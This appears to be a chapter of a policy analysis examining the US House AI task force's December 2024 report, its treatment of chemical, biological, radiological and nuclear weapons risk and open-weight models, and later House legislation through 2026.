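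CNA also reported that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and was away until after the November midterm elections. States such as California and New York were setting the binding safety rules for frontier developers. The House and Senate proposals and Anthropic's draft would all override at least some state rules, so a weak federal law could leave the country less protected against weapons misuse than no federal law.

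## The House task force report of December 2024

The House task force, led by Jay Obernolte, published its report on 17 December 2024, seven months after the Senate roadmap. The report was more sceptical than the roadmap about the weapons risk and found little evidence for restricting open-weight models. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act nineteen months later.

Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Hakeem Jeffries had set up the task force to keep America leading in AI. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) describes guiding principles and recommendations that the task force developed in consultation with the committees that write the laws. Obernolte, who co-chaired the task force with Ted Lieu, has a master's degree in AI, and Lieu studied computer science. The other 22 members included a physicist, Bill Foster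 of Illinois, and several doctors, so the group was better prepared than most of Congress for a technical argument about weapons. The task force consulted more than a hundred experts over about ten months.

The report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters and is 253 pages long, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives its length as 273 pages. The difference probably depends on whether the front matter and appendices are counted.

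### Where the weapons are

Most of the 15 chapters cover subjects such as health care, farming, copyright and small business. Three of them bear on weapons.

| Chapter | What the task force recommended | Bearing on CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Oversight of military AI and autonomous weapons, more training at the Defense Department, cooperation with other countries on military uses | Concerns AI in America's own forces |
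| Research, development and standards | Federal support for basic research, including on how to evaluate AI, and a part in international standards | Could improve tests of uplift, but obliges nobody to run them |
| Open and closed systems | Support for open models, continued monitoring of their risks, a focus on demonstrable harm | Contains the main discussion of CBRN threats |

The national security chapter, where a reader would probably look first for biological weapons, is mostly about something else. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee taking the lead in hearings. That is a reasonable request, but it concerns how the United States uses its own weapons. It doesn't address the risk of a chatbot helping someone with a pathogen, and overseeing chatbots is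 outside the committee's role.

The chapter's approach suits the risk of AI in nuclear command better, because there the government is the user and Congress can question the people responsible. In April 2023 Lieu introduced a bill with Don Beyer of Virginia, who also later joined the task force, to forbid federal spending on systems that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, but a milder version of the idea became law in the defence authorisation act that Biden signed on 23 December 2024, six days after the task force reported. The act made it United States policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

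The research chapter addresses the lack of good ways to measure how much a model helps someone make CBRN weapons, a problem Titus and Casagrande had described to senators a year earlier. More money for evaluation research would help, but better tests improve safety only if someone has to run them. The task force did not recommend requiring developers to test their models for CBRN risks before release.

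The task force discussed CBRN threats in its chapter on open and closed systems, and so treated them mainly as a possible argument for restricting open-weight models. A closed chatbot with weak filters can also help an attacker, and someone can steal a closed model's weights. In December 2024, the main protections against both were the companies' own policies and their voluntary agreements with the government.

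### The reasoning on open-weight models

The task force found that evidence for restricting open models is currently limited. This finding closely follows the July 2024 study of open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.

NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to the risk already posed by closed models and other technology. This applies the idea of uplift to the decision whether to release a model. Publishing the weights of a model that contains a good deal of dangerous biological knowledge may carry zero marginal risk if everyone who might misuse it can get the same help elsewhere.

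The answer depends on what the open model is compared with. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with a search engine, 11 with a closed chatbot whose filters block most dangerous questions, and 15 with an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The open model adds five successes over the search engine and four over the closed chatbot. Those four result from publishing the weights instead of keeping them on a company's servers. If the closed chatbot's filters are useless and 15 people succeed with it too, publishing the weights adds no successes, even though AI still adds five over the search engine.

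NTIA's *Public Safety* examines two risks of open models. One is that they might make it easier for people without expertise to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, and the other is cyberattacks. A developer might reduce the CBRN risk by weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing the weights. But NTIA said that there was limited technical understanding of how well different safeguards work, and that those available for closed models might give significant additional protection.

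NTIA's *Policy Approaches* sets out the argument for restrictions. Limiting access to models trained on biological data could make it harder to design and make biological weapons, and limiting the most advanced open-weight models could stop rival countries from building on them. One option was for an agency to review and approve a model's licence before the developer published the weights.

NTIA decided against restrictions for now but said the evidence did not rule them out in the future. It wanted the government to compare new evidence with thresholds set in advance and to act if a model crossed them.

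The House task force gave the first half of that conclusion more prominence than the second. Its statement that there is currently "limited evidence that open models should be restricted" is true, and "currently" leaves room for a change of mind. But there was also limited evidence that publishing powerful models was safe, and a member of Congress who read only the key findings would not learn that. The task force also recommended monitoring but set no threshold for action, so a committee can watch the evidence get steadily worse without ever being committed to act.

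### Does the evidence support the finding?

The two controlled comparisons available by December 2024, from RAND and OpenAI, found no statistically significant effect. But both were small, and neither tested an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which is the case that matters for this finding.

A null result from a small study should change a reader's mind only a little. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices, for instance, had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would therefore produce a null result about 64 per cent of the time if the models doubled the odds, and 95 per cent of the time if they had no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50 per cent to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 per cent. That is far from showing that the models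 are harmless.

However, in September 2024 OpenAI rated its new o1 model a "medium" CBRN risk, a level none of its earlier models had reached, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI was judging its own closed model, and the finding concerned experts, who already know a lot. Still, the rating suggested that the results from 2023 models were going out of date.

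The best defence of waiting is that open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. If the closed models start to give serious help with biology, the government has some months to decide what to do before an equally capable open model appears. Monitoring closed models can therefore inform the decision about the next open model, even though nobody can recall weights that are already published.

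The length of that warning soon became a problem. On 20 January 2025, about a month after the task force reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Those tests don't measure how much a model can help someone make weapons. But R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI first released o1, which left Congress very little time to act, given that the task force had taken ten months to write its report.

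DeepSeek's release of R1 was also a good argument for the task force's side, because an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped it, and attackers anywhere can download the model. NTIA's point about keeping American models from rivals is weaker once the rivals have good models of their own. But someone who thinks the danger is real could argue that the same facts are a reason to seek an agreement with China, and that the United States can't easily ask for one while it publishes comparable models itself.

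Judging each model by its marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose five developers publish open models one after another, and each model helps one more volunteer in a hundred succeed than the model before. The marginal risk of each release is one person, which may never look large enough to justify a restriction, but together the five releases have raised the number of successes from 10 to 15 in a hundred. A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, would avoid this problem. A moving baseline is still right for deciding whether to block a particular model, because blocking the fifth would prevent only one of the five extra successes.

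OpenAI later showed how a developer could produce the kind of evidence the task force lacked. Before publishing the weights of two language models in August 2025, it gave the larger one extra training in biology to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold and did not go substantially beyond what existing open models could do. This is the right test for an open model because it assumes the safeguards are gone. But OpenAI ran it voluntarily, and the task force's recommendations would not have required other companies to do the same.

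### Skills, equipment and materials

The task force also recommended judging CBRN threats by whether the people involved have the scientific, technical and material resources to carry them out. A person who has read an accurate explanation of a weapon is much less dangerous than one who also has a laboratory, supplies and trained colleagues. Ng had made much the same argument to senators with his comparison to winning an Olympic medal.

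The Center for AI Policy praised the report as a significant achievement in building consensus and supported several of its recommendations. Its main objection was to the report's neglect of catastrophic risk, about which it had "serious reservations". The center counted one use of the word "catastrophic" in 273 pages, in a footnote. It also objected that the discussion of CBRN threats rested on the implicit assumption that AI would never be able to "effectively coach rogue states or terrorists" in building such weapons.

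"Never" is too strong, since a task force that believed this would have had no reason to recommend monitoring. But the criticism identifies a real weakness. Counting an attacker's resources works well if AI doesn't change them, and the worry is that it might. A chatbot that explains why an experiment failed supplies some of the scientific skill the attacker was supposed to lack.

The recommendation is sound for nuclear weapons, because coaching cannot provide the nuclear material. The case is less clear for chemical weapons, where some ingredients are controlled, and least clear for biological weapons, where knowledge and practical skill make up more of the difficulty. A single rule for all four parts of CBRN may therefore be too relaxed for biological weapons.

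The 2025 laboratory trial gives the task force some support here, because models gave novices no measurable advantage on the trial's main outcome. But the trial doesn't show how much models would help a group that already has a laboratory and a few trained people, which is the group to worry about by the task force's own reasoning.

### The principles, applied to a biological weapon

The task force set out general principles for deciding when AI needs new rules, including asking whether an issue is truly new to AI, relying on each sector's regulators, and taking an incremental approach. These principles could apply, for example, when someone with no training in biology asks a chatbot for help making a dangerous pathogen.

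The novelty test separates the man's conduct, which existing law already covers, from the developer's, which it mostly doesn't. Making a biological weapon has been a federal crime for decades, and separate rules cover laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs. If the man makes the pathogen, prosecutors don't need an AI law to charge him, so the test suggests leaving that part of the law alone. The new element is that a company's product has given him patient, personal instruction that he could previously have got only from an expert, who might have refused or called the police. Existing law requires little of the company to prevent this. The test can't settle how much the instruction helped, and Zuckerberg would say there was nothing new about it.

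Relying on sector regulators works well when AI enters a field that already has a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration can judge an AI system that reads X-rays because it already judges medical devices. No regulator has the same authority over a general chatbot that answers a question about pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services oversees laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but neither the person asking the question nor the chatbot company is running a registered laboratory. The approach would work better at the point where that person has to order genetic material, but only if Congress made synthesis screening a legal duty.

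Incremental rules are sensible when mistakes are small and frequent. A regulator can watch how an AI hiring tool treats a thousand applicants and then adjust the rule, but can't learn that way from biological attacks. Congress could still proceed in small steps that don't depend on an attack happening. It could first require the largest developers to report the results of their biological risk tests, then standardise the tests, and only then decide whether a bad result should delay a release, learning from each step before taking the next.

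That sequence would have been consistent with everything the task force wrote and placed almost no burden on drug researchers. The Romney bill, introduced in the Senate two days after the task force reported, went straight to the last step. Many intermediate positions were possible, but neither chamber adopted one before that Congress ended.

### Who liked it

Supporters of open models were pleased. In one of fifteen reactions collected by Iyer and Hendrix, the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technology, praised the report's support for open source. *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, published by From the New World, welcomed the report's focus on "real, demonstrable threats" instead of speculative ones and expressed hope that Congress would override state AI laws.

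Demonstrable harm is an awkward standard for weapons because it can be read in two ways. If it requires that someone has already died, Congress can act only after an attack. If a controlled test showing uplift is enough, the standard is good and close to what Titus wanted. People who favored either reading could accept the phrase, which probably helped 24 members of two parties sign the same document.

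The task force released its report as Republicans prepared to take full control of Congress and the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). The new administration largely shared the task force's view of open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them.

### What the House did next

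Task force members had biosecurity proposals that did not become recommendations. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced House versions of Markey's two biosecurity bills in July 2023. In September 2024, the House science committee approved a bill on technical standards for screening synthetic DNA. None of these bills became law, and Eshoo retired from Congress in January 2025.

The clearest House action on AI and terrorism since then came from outside the task force. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 1736 on 27 February 2025. The bill, US Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), would require the homeland security secretary to assess every year the threat from terrorist organisations that use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

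The House passed the bill by voice vote on 19 November 2025, so there is no record of how each member voted. The Congressional Record's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* shows that Michael Guest of Mississippi moved to suspend the rules, a procedure for uncontroversial bills that limits debate to forty minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to its homeland security committee the next day, and LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) listed no later action as of early September 2026.

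The bill's supporters emphasized other terrorist uses of AI more than weapons. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, spoke of terrorists using AI to "spread propaganda, recruit members, and plan attacks", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. According to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 1736*, a summary of the bill, the assessments would also cover the use of AI to develop dangerous weapons. That would make the bill a modest version of the monitoring the task force had recommended. Pfluger's substitute, US Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736*, starts from a similar premise, declaring the threat a matter of national security and its challenges "not well understood".

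Biological attacks are so rare that an annual assessment is a poor way to learn about them, though it works well for propaganda, which is common. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate Ng's method, a chatbot raises the expected number of attacks from one a century to one every twenty years. Over five years, the chance of seeing no attack is about 95 per cent at the lower rate and 78 per cent at the higher one. Five annual reports of no attacks would therefore be the most likely result even if the risk had risen fivefold. The department would have to look at failed attempts, intelligence about what groups are trying to do, and tests of the models.

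The bill also covers only terrorist organisations, so it would be of little use in cases like those Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which trained researchers made requests to Claude. The assessments could be weak on biology if the administration dissolves the department's specialist CBRN office, as it proposed for 2026, and leaves people who mostly study propaganda to write them.

In its chapter on state law, the task force described overriding state laws as a complicated choice and recommended a study of existing AI rules across sectors. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That September, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help with CBRN weapons.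 The House provision would probably have made that law unenforceable.

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is the closest the House has come to a rule about weapons uplift. Scott Franklin of Florida, another Republican from the task force, offered it with him. The bill keeps the idea of marginal risk in its exception for publicly available information. But it drops the preference for leaving AI to each sector's regulators, because it would put general-purpose models under the Commerce Department. Obernolte may not have changed his mind about that principle, but in offering the bill he accepted that somebody has to be responsible for a chatbot that can help with a pathogen.
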